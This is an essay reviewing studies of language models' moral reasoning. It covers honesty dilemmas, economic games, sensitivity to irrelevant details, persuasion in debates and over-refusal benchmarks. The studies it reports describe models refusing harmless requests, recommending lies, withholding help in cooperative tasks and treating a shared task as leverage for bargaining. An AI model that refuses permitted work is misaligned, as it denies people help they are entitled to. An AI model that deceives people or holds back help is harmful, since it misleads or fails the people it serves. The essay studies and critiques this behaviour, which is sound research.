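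Flip rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the less common answer will nearly always look less stable. Suppose a model answers 100 cases, 80 honestly and 20 deceptively, and then answers them all again with the same totals. The same number of answers must have changed in each direction. If ten changed each way, half of the deceptive answers flipped but only one in eight of the honest ones. A model that mostly recommends honesty would therefore show this asymmetry even if its internal states had no special arrangement. This doesn't explain why reasoning produces a net increase in honesty, though.

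Another test is less open to this objection. The researchers took two chains of thought that ended in the same answer and moved gradually between the internal states just before that answer. If deceptive answers occupy small, separate regions, the path between two of them should sometimes pass through states that don't produce a deceptive answer. In Gemma 3 12B, all 192 paths between honest answers kept the same answer, but only 161 of the 192 between deceptive answers did. The difference was larger in Olmo 3 7B, where all 294 honest paths kept the same answer but only 146 deceptive ones did. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, every path kept the same answer, and small differences appeared only when the researchers added noise. Some models therefore seem to have small, separate regions of deception, but the pattern is not general enough to explain why reasoning made all of the models more honest.

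The noise experiment also gave a different result for direct answers, where noise had no significant effect except for Gemma 3 12B on DailyDilemmas. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise builds up over a long chain of thought but acts only once on a direct answer. That is plausible, but it means the test reveals little about how stable the models' first responses were.

Reasoning also changed different models' answers on different dilemmas. For an average pair of models, it turned both answers from deceptive to honest in only 17% of the dilemmas where it did so for at least one. The researchers conclude that the effect depends more on the model than on the dilemma. But reasoning can only turn an answer honest if the direct answer was deceptive, so models whose direct answers were deceptive on different dilemmas would overlap little even if they all reasoned well.

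### Verdicts on a hundred dilemmas

Reasoning has a smaller effect on moral questions that aren't about honesty. Madur gave five models 100 scenarios with thinking mode on and off, asked each question three times, and compared the majority verdicts. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos, and policy questions such as predictive policing. Thinking changed the verdict in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

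Some of these changes probably happened by chance rather than because of reasoning. When a model answered the same question three times in the same mode, its verdicts differed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. Madur did not compare two batches of direct answers, which would have shown how often the majority verdict changes by chance.

The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, choosing from six labels such as "utilitarian" and "deontological". Thinking changed the label in 9% to 19% of cases, and in every model it changed the label more often than the verdict. Haidt's theory that people reach a verdict first and then find reasons for it predicts something like this. But there were six possible labels and only two possible verdicts, so the labels could vary more, and they were also less consistent when a model answered repeatedly in the same mode.

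Madur's most interesting result is that, on the 21 scenarios where the five models' direct answers disagreed, the models agreed more on average after thinking. Of the ten possible pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed without thinking and 6.7 with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. We would expect verdicts to converge like this if thinking helps models notice what matters in a hard case.

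The answers would probably also have converged somewhat without any reasoning. Madur selected these scenarios because the direct answers disagreed, and some of that disagreement was probably accidental. Accidental disagreements tend to disappear when the models answer again, an effect called regression to the mean. The other 79 scenarios began with perfect agreement, so their agreement could only fall. In four of them, one model dissented, so four of the ten pairs of models no longer agreed. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement rose only from about 903 pairs in 1,000 to about 915.

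The rise on the disputed scenarios is also statistically fragile. Its p-value is 0.026, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in forty. But Madur made around twenty comparisons, so at least one was likely to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Madur says that the result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

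The models' chains of thought also differed greatly in length, so thinking mode was a different treatment for each model. Longer chains did not always go with more changed verdicts. Qwen3.5 wrote the most and changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5, which averaged 84 tokens, changed six times as many as Gemini, which averaged 532. Because Claude and GPT-5.5 wrote short chains, their results provide little evidence of how long deliberation would affect their verdicts.

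Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing deliberation, since a model that deliberates should ignore irrelevant details. Ten base scenarios each came in three versions that differed in a demographic detail, such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the detail in three of the ten scenarios without thinking, and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. These results are encouraging, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved by only one scenario.

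Many of these scenarios come from well-known philosophical literature that the models were almost certainly trained on. When all five models approve of diverting the trolley both with and without reasoning, they may be repeating the standard answer. Reasoning is unlikely to change an answer that a model has memorised along with the arguments for it.

A researcher can also ask for reflection in the prompt instead of switching on a thinking mode. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, presenting each as both an urgent decision and a reflective one. This resembles the experiments that put people under time pressure, except that calling a decision urgent does not reduce the computation available to a model. *CORDA* does not report separate results for the two framings, so it doesn't show whether asking for reflection has any effect.

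CORDA does show how firmly models hold to their defaults. The researchers gave them explicit priorities, such as minimising the number of people harmed. All ten models diverted the trolley in more than 90% of runs, but nine declined to push the bystander in more than half of runs, even when their instructions required it. The models complied even less often when the instructions required throwing somebody out of a lifeboat or harvesting a patient's organs. We would expect this pattern from the kind of learned aversion Cushman describes, which attaches to pushing people but not to pulling levers. However, the pattern does not prove that the models act from habit, because a model that deliberates might also conclude that it should disobey an instruction to kill someone.

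### Economic games

In several economic games, reasoning has made models less generous. One of them is the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Player i ends up with

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/N) Σⱼ cⱼ

where e is the starting amount, cᵢ is what player i contributes, α is the multiplier and N is the number of players.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put players in groups of four, gave each player 100 points, and let them contribute all or none. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the group, so a player who contributes gets 50 points back and gives 50 to each of the other three. Each player finishes with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. But a player always earns 50 more by keeping the points, whatever the others do.

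OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%. All of these trials used the same model, so differences in training can't explain the drop. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o to earn as much as possible, but in one trial its last reasoning step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

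They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models in several games, with 100 trials for each. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give 100 points to the other, who receives double that amount. In the dictator game, a player decides how to split 100 points with a partner who has none.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Same model? | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed | Dictator game: average points given |
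|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | No | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | No | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | No | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Yes | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41 → 32 |

The largest drops in cooperation come from comparisons between different models, so post-training may explain much of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in the table tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning hardly changed its cooperation in two of the games, but led it to give away nine fewer points in the third. The comparisons within a single model therefore show a very large effect in GPT-4o and a mostly small one in Claude. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, so not every model is generous when it answers directly.

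Cooperative groups also earn more when the same members play repeatedly. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others contributed, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar contrast in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each, and in every round they could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5 and 9.

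In the paper's only comparison within a single model, contributions rose with more reasoning, contrary to what its title suggests. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from one run, in which players mostly contributed either a lot or very little, so this is weak evidence that reasoning makes o3-mini more generous. But it counts against the idea that more reasoning always produces more selfishness.

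### What newer models do

The models in those experiments are now old, and results from newer models look different. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated for about ten rounds. In the games that measure cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that trained a model explained more of this variation than whether it was a reasoning model.

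Two of the models were tested both with and without thinking, and it made almost no difference to how often either cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one mode and 39.8% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. This was a weak test because Affonso let models write about their choice in each round even without thinking, so it compared some written reasoning with more of it rather than with a direct answer.

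Cooperation fell over time among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 56.8%. If better reasoning alone made models selfish, cooperation should have fallen in both groups.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations in a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, while three older models without reasoning ranged from 43% to 57%. Overall, then, the reasoning models were no less cooperative. They adjusted sharply to their partner, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous one and 18% with one that exploited them.

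The same researchers also ran what amounts to a contrast pair, keeping the story of the game but changing the payoffs so that cooperating was better for a player whatever the partner did. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time and kept reacting to the partner's reputation and earlier moves, which no longer mattered. In one round Claude 3.5 chose the uncooperative option to secure "at least 7 points", although that option could have earned it only 3. The newer models cooperated in every round.

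In this game the older models acted from habit, in the sense that their learned responses to a partner persisted after the reason for them had gone. The newer models' improvement did not depend much on written reasoning. When de Melo and colleagues turned the newer models' thinking down to its minimum, the models still cooperated in every round of every condition, with one exception. Much of the improvement seems to come from training. The researchers acknowledge that the two generations of models differ in many ways, and recommend comparing a single model with thinking on and off.

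### Explaining the disagreement

Reasoning may move a model towards whatever a careful treatment of the question usually recommends. In a dilemma about taking credit for a colleague's work, most careful writing favours honesty, and so does post-training. A public goods game looks like an exercise from an economics textbook, where the standard solution is to contribute nothing. The prompt mentions points and payoffs but no person who will suffer. A model that works through the payoffs will find that solution, and choosing it is not obviously unethical when the points are worthless and the other players are anonymous.

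The results also depend heavily on which game the model plays. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has no thinking mode, cooperated in 96% of trials of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma, in roughly half of de Melo and colleagues' rounds, and in 8.3% of Affonso's. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 12.5% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated, so exploitative opponents don't fully explain the low figure. Because the same model's results differ so much, it would be rash to treat any of these games as a measure of its generosity.

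The type of game cannot explain everything. In the experiment behind *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another at no cost to themselves, so they had no strategic reason to withhold help. Some models still withheld it, and their private reasoning mentioned keeping information back or sharing it only on certain conditions. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. The researchers did not run o3 without reasoning, and they acknowledge that such passages may rationalise a choice instead of determining it. Still, the passages suggest that o3 treated a collaborative task as a negotiation.

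This could be because of the kind of reasoning that training rewarded. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a checkable answer, which may encourage the models to look for something to maximise. Li and Shirado suggest something similar, tracing some reasoning techniques back to programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. But this can't be the whole explanation. In their own data, GPT-4o became much less cooperative when it reasoned, although OpenAI had not built it as a reasoning model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which does have a thinking mode, changed little in the same game.

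A model's release date matters less than who trained it and how. The newest models in Affonso's study include some of the most cooperative and some of the least. It seems likely that the task determines the direction of reasoning's effect, while post-training determines its size. An experiment could test this by giving the same models honesty dilemmas and public goods games, with thinking on and off and the same amount of reasoning in each. If the task does determine the direction, a single model should become more honest and less generous when it reasons.

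### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

When an answer changes after a chain of thought, the comparison cannot establish that the arguments changed it, because turning on reasoning changes several things at once. The model receives a different instruction, performs more computation and produces a long text with some randomness in it. Any of these could change the answer.

Yuan and colleagues found that telling a model to deliberate is sometimes enough to change its answer. They took cases in which reasoning had changed the answer and asked the model for a decision after each sentence of its chain of thought. Often the model had already switched to the honest answer when it was told to deliberate, before the first sentence. A request to think carefully may act as a cue for more scrupulous answers, in which case part of the apparent effect of deliberation is itself a habit.

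They also tested whether the decision could be predicted from the reasoning. They took chains of thought from Gemma 3 27B, half ending in honesty and half in deception, and cut each one off just before the decision became explicit. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the decision from the remaining text, which averaged about 1,000 words. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty and 53% of the time when it recommended deception.

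One of the deceptive cases shows why guessing the decision was hard. A babysitter has secretly given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma lists the advantages and drawbacks of blaming the child and of the babysitter claiming to have eaten it, and calls the second a direct lie. It then recommends that lie, mainly to protect the child. A reader who stopped before the decision would have had little reason to expect this.

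Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect. The comparison with chance is misleading. A rater that guessed "honest" 97% of the time, regardless of the text, would have identified only 3% of the deceptive endings. Out of 100 chains of each kind, this rater labelled about 53 of the deceptive ones and only three of the honest ones as deceptive, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. The text therefore contained considerable information about the ending, though the rater missed nearly half of the deceptive cases.

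Later versions of the test support the same conclusion. Given the first 1,000 words of each chain, the raters identified 70% of deceptive endings for Gemma, 73% for Olmo and 81% for Qwen. Some of those texts will have revealed the decision, so the figures overstate how well the arguments predict it. Even perfect prediction would not show that the arguments produced the decision, because a model could settle on an answer early and then write arguments to match.

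Models may also answer less consistently without reasoning, which makes the baseline uncertain. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in social dilemmas, varying how much past play they could see. Without reasoning, cooperation depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. In one game with 40 past rounds in view, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 30.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points across three runs. An experimenter who recorded only one of those runs could find that reasoning made the model more cooperative or less, depending on the seed.

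To isolate the effect of the arguments, an experimenter would have to keep the instruction and the amount of text the same and change only the content. For instance, GPT-4o could write fifteen steps about what each player owes the group instead of fifteen about the payoffs. If it still stopped contributing, the content of the steps could hardly be the reason.

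## Testing models on new and altered dilemmas

Asking a model to explain its answer to a famous dilemma does little to show whether it reasoned or recalled, because it may have memorised the arguments along with the usual verdict. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs either a case the model has not seen or a familiar case altered so that the remembered answer is wrong.

### The facsimile problem

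Julia Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. The roadmap distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations), so a model could perform well from habit alone.

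Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026) that language models have essentially memorised the internet, including experts' moral test questions and the commentary on them. He and his colleagues want new questions designed to reveal when a model is guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Their example involves artificial insemination and a confusing set of family relationships.

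In *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides, Moore and Gottlieb give a similar case in two versions. A man does not know that he is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everybody's knowledge and consent. The child would be the husband's half-sibling either way, so a model that reacts to this relationship as it would to incest will condemn both. But the versions differ in secrecy, consent and sex, so a model that judges them differently may be responding to only one of these.

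The roadmap also recommends asking the same question in several wordings and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

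Finally, the roadmap proposes varying the details of each scenario, both morally relevant and irrelevant ones. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

### Counting changed verdicts

Researchers can measure this with contrast pairs. In a hypothetical experiment, three models each judge 40 pairs in which the two dilemmas differ in something relevant and 40 in which they differ in something irrelevant. The experimenter counts how often each model's verdict changes within a pair.

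| Invented model | Changed after a relevant change | Changed after an irrelevant change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 50 points |
| B | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 points |
| C | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 2.5 points |

Model A distinguishes relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Model B tends to change its answer after either kind, so it would look like the most sensitive of the three to an experimenter who tried only relevant changes. Model C tends to keep the same answer throughout, and would look like the most reliable if the experimenter tried only irrelevant changes.

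With so few pairs, some of the gap may be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of change, and the pairs are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/40 + p₂(1 − p₂)/40)

This comes to about 10 points for A, 8 for B and 4 for C. Only A's gap is more than twice its standard error, so the experimenter could not be confident that B or C responds to moral relevance at all.

A perfect score may be lower than 40 out of 40, because consent can be relevant to a case and still be outweighed by something else, and a careful judge would then keep the same verdict. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which relevant changes should reverse the verdict, and in which direction.

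### Stories and feelings that should not matter

People's moral behaviour sometimes seems to depend on trivial things. In one experiment, shoppers were more helpful when they could smell something pleasant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models by putting a short, unrelated story before a moral question. They used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories, about things such as a picnic, getting ready for work and a foul smell. The word "Later" separated the story from the dilemma. When models answered two-option dilemmas directly, the researchers used the models' probabilities to determine the answers, averaging over both orders of the options.

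In difficult dilemmas, the stories moved the probability of an answer by 10 to 21 points on average. In easy ones, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, where unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by about 30 points compared with no story. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by no more than 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop must have come from the presence of a story before the question, whether or not it was unpleasant.

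The emotional content mattered more when the models judged somebody else's behaviour. After an unpleasant story, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-4B made little difference. In one chain of thought, Qwen noted that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and took this into account. It seems to have used the details of the case to predict what a person in that mood would do, instead of working out what they should do.

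Three of the four models in the main experiment were very small, and the effects were consistently weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* warns against judging AI by conversations with weaker models and recommends using the best ones with reasoning enabled. The same warning applies to experiments, so these results may not hold for the largest models.

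Newer and larger models seem steadier. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added feelings to descriptions of situations. "Buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version, and remorse replaced joy in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. Across 4,678 everyday situations on which people tend to disagree, positive feelings raised Qwen3 8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points and negative feelings lowered them by 1.15. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. People who rated the altered situations showed no such systematic shift.

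Saim and Jiang also used a published collection of cases that come in groups of four. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Her reason is their anniversary, her birthday, his brother's death, or her having cheated on him. The first two claims are reasonable and the others are not. The researchers added the same feeling to all four cases. This shouldn't change which claims are more reasonable, but it led models to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases.

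Some of these feelings may be relevant. Unlike most negative feelings, remorse made actions more acceptable to the models. There is some reason for this, since someone who feels remorse has at least recognised a possible wrong. One of the templates also began "Out of", as in "Out of anger", which gives the person a motive, and many moral theories hold that motives matter. The reversed dinner claims are harder to excuse because the feeling was the same on both sides of the comparison.

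### Details that change people's minds

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, altered dilemmas in ways that are known to affect people. In one of their cases, killing the leader of a gang is the only way to save its hostages. They could spell out the benefit of killing him, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace the hostages with "your family". The shift they measured was

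P(break the rule | altered case) − P(break the rule | original case)

One study gave 22 models 302 dilemmas and up to three alterations of each. It presented every version 60 times, using different question forms and both orders of the options, to keep the format from determining the answer. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Enabling reasoning changed this only slightly.

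A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found that their answers shifted about as much as the models' did. Family ties moved people the most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3, whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its answers where they changed theirs.

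How strictly a model followed the rules in the original cases did not predict how far it would shift. A developer who tested only those cases would therefore learn little about which model would still follow the rules when someone described the stakes more vividly.

It is less clear that the models were deliberating. All the alterations favoured breaking the rule, and there were no irrelevant ones for comparison, so the results cannot distinguish a model like A from one like B. Spelling out the benefit also added few facts, because the original case already said that killing the leader was the only way to save the hostages. A model that had given proper weight to their lives had little reason to change its answer when the prompt mentioned them again.

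### Ten rounds of argument

Models also change their moral positions during long conversations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. Each model then spent ten rounds either debating the question with a model from another company or reading that model's attempts to persuade it, before answering again.

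After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. The models also had to choose between tools whose use implied a position. After debates, these choices changed in about 40% of cases for both models, so Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. Stated positions mostly changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on.

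The results fit Haidt's theory that other people's arguments change verdicts more often than private reflection does, since thinking mode changed at most 9% of verdicts in Madur's experiment. But Madur used different models and questions from Geng and colleagues, who chose safety requests on which their two models had already disagreed. This choice probably made the models' answers easier to change.

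A deliberating agent should change its mind when given a good argument, so a high rate of change is not a failure in itself. Comparing the rates for different kinds of argument is more informative. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when given information and in 64.4% when given "elite cues", which appeal to the views of prominent people. If the quality of the reasons had decided the outcome, we would expect a larger difference. A more direct test would keep the length and confidence of the arguments the same and make half of them invalid.

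### Refusing harmless requests

Some refusals are habits set off by the wrong cue. A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Researchers call this mistake over-refusal, and it is what one would expect from a cached aversion.

Röttger and colleagues created XSTest in 2023 to measure over-refusal, the tendency of models to refuse safe requests. The test contains 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words in a harmless sense, and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are essential because a model could avoid over-refusal without any judgment by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright.

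Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, *OR-Bench* (2025), with 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. They tried it on 32 models and found that models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. In terms of the invented models above, training had raised both rates without widening the gap much. This points more to a general readiness to refuse than to an assessment of each request.

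More recent models rarely refuse to discuss moral problems as such. In Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 declined to answer only one of 500 dilemmas. Those dilemmas were not written to look dangerous, however, so the figure does not show how the model would treat requests that do. Low refusal rates on XSTest would also be hard to interpret today, because its prompts have been public since 2023 and a model may simply have learned to treat particular ones, such as the question about killing a Python process, as exceptions.

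### Grading the reasoning

A verdict carries little information, especially when only two are possible. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgments. Some researchers therefore grade the steps that lead to the verdict.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that in most published dilemmas, the writer has already picked out much of what matters for the model. The writer keeps only the relevant details, describes them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a choice between two actions. A reader can assume that whatever the text mentions is important. In life, people first have to notice what is important among everything else going on.

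They asked six models to list the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would want to know. People without training in philosophy did the same, and about 590 others compared the answers in pairs. The researchers turned these comparisons into a score β for each model, with the human answers at zero. The probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

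P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

On twelve published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o was the best at identifying relevant features, with a β of 0.33, meaning judges preferred its list about 58% of the time. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases in plainer language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these cases, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning judges preferred its list about 41% of the time, down from about 53%.

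The reversal is real but fairly small, and it has more than one possible cause. The second set of cases was at once new, less tidy and less loaded, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models had been relying on memory or on the helpful wording. Testing old cases with added clutter and new cases without any would separate the two explanations. The human answers were also the best of several for each case, which made them harder to beat. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than anyone else. Perhaps training in ethics does not help people notice what matters in everyday situations, or perhaps it does and untrained judges can't tell.

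*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list of criteria that philosophers wrote for a good analysis, such as identifying the people affected. Another model checks each answer against the criteria. Strong models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance, which suggests they often overlooked things an expert would consider.

Zhu and Lazar dispute that conclusion. An essay about a dilemma does not have to mention everything relevant, so they gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. Points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one. Many of the models' extra points concerned good method, such as separating facts from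 assumptions. The models and the philosophers each added about the same number of points about consequences.

They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. *MoReBench* requires criteria that most good answers would meet. They had GPT-5.4 check the criteria against this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro review its changes, and 44% of the criteria needed rewriting. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

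I accept their criticism of the original scores, but the new ones don't establish much about deliberation. Looser criteria are easier to meet, and two of the scored models helped to loosen them. Small models also did surprisingly well. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 after the rewriting, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4, yet this is the model whose verdicts moved by about 50 points after an unpleasant story. Evidently a model can list the relevant considerations while something else determines its verdict.

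A model may produce such a list out of habit, since points like "consider everyone affected" and "be honest about uncertainty" suit almost any dilemma. One could test this by grading a model's list for one dilemma against the philosophers' criteria for an unrelated one. If the score stayed high, the list would be generic.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results concern tidy, explicit dilemmas and do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons, but their warning about poor elicitation applies more widely. For example, RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle step by step, and traced much of the models' poor performance to the output format it required and the way it framed the task.

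### Who decides what is relevant

Every test of this kind depends on someone's view of what matters. Shaw and colleagues removed stories about events like a death in the family, because grief might excuse a person from ordinary duties, but they admit that irrelevance is still subjective. Saim and Jiang could at least point to people whose ratings did not shift, which is useful evidence, although people can also overlook things that matter.

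Using a model as the judge is also a problem, because the judge needs the same competence that the test is meant to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should make no moral difference, so nobody has to decide which answers are correct. It does this across many kinds of moral concern and social setting. However, someone must still decide which changes are morally irrelevant. Testing for stability alone would also favour the rigid model C, which could overlook the same important feature every time.

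Moral disagreement makes the choice harder. Cultures and philosophers differ, for example, on whether a family tie justifies breaking a rule. Models add another complication, which the roadmap calls pluralism. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A changed verdict may then mean that the new wording led the model to answer from a different perspective, not that it gave some fact more weight. May and his co-authors suggest that different cultures may eventually need separate tests.

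For some purposes the experimenter can avoid the dispute by stating the standard in the prompt. If the prompt says that a hospital's policy makes consent decisive, the model's answer should depend on consent, even if the model would otherwise weigh it differently. This tests whether the model can apply a given standard, which is a narrower ability than working out what matters without being told.

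### How new a new dilemma is

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues took unusual care to avoid testing models on dilemmas they had memorised. They collected 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from the second half of 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they used. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's typical language, then asked it three times whether the rewritten version seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised, which left 1,618 dilemmas.

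The models' verdicts were close to people's when people agreed with one another, and less so the more people disagreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. This could be a habit of reassuring the person who asks. But a model that had weighed the case carefully might also reach the same verdict every time, and it seems unreasonable to require its verdicts to vary as much as those of different people.

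The filter shows that GPT-4o-mini could no longer identify where a dilemma came from, but not that the dilemma was unfamiliar. A quarrel over who should pay for a brother's degree resembles thousands of older quarrels, and a model can have a ready answer to such quarrels without having memorised any one of them. Keeping one post in fourteen may also have favoured bland or unusual cases.

Machine-written dilemmas have a similar limitation. Geng and colleagues had models write new questions, but the questions were about 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's *Justice*, one of the best-known introductions to the subject. Kilov and colleagues started from unpublished stories, which protects better against memorisation, but they then had GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, rewrite the stories.

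Most of these methods change the wording or surface details, as the paraphrases in *Think Before You Lie* did. They provide less evidence about how a model handles familiar considerations in combinations that were not in its training data. An experimenter could study this directly by training a small model on cases about consent and cases about emergencies, leaving out every case that involves both, and then testing it on cases that combine them.

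## Whether the written reasoning decides the choice

A model's written reasoning may produce its choice or justify a choice the model has already made, or both the reasoning and the choice may follow from something else, such as the model's first reading of the case.

A model that handles a company's email might write that an employee has asked for her medical note to be sent, and then forward it. An experimenter can replace that sentence with one about her privacy. If the written reasoning produced the choice, the model should now be more likely to withhold the note. If the model had already settled on forwarding, the edit should make little difference, but pushing the model towards withholding before it writes should change the written reasoning. If the model's reading of the thread produced the written reasoning and the choice separately, removing the employee's request from the thread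 should change both, while editing the reasoning should not change the choice.

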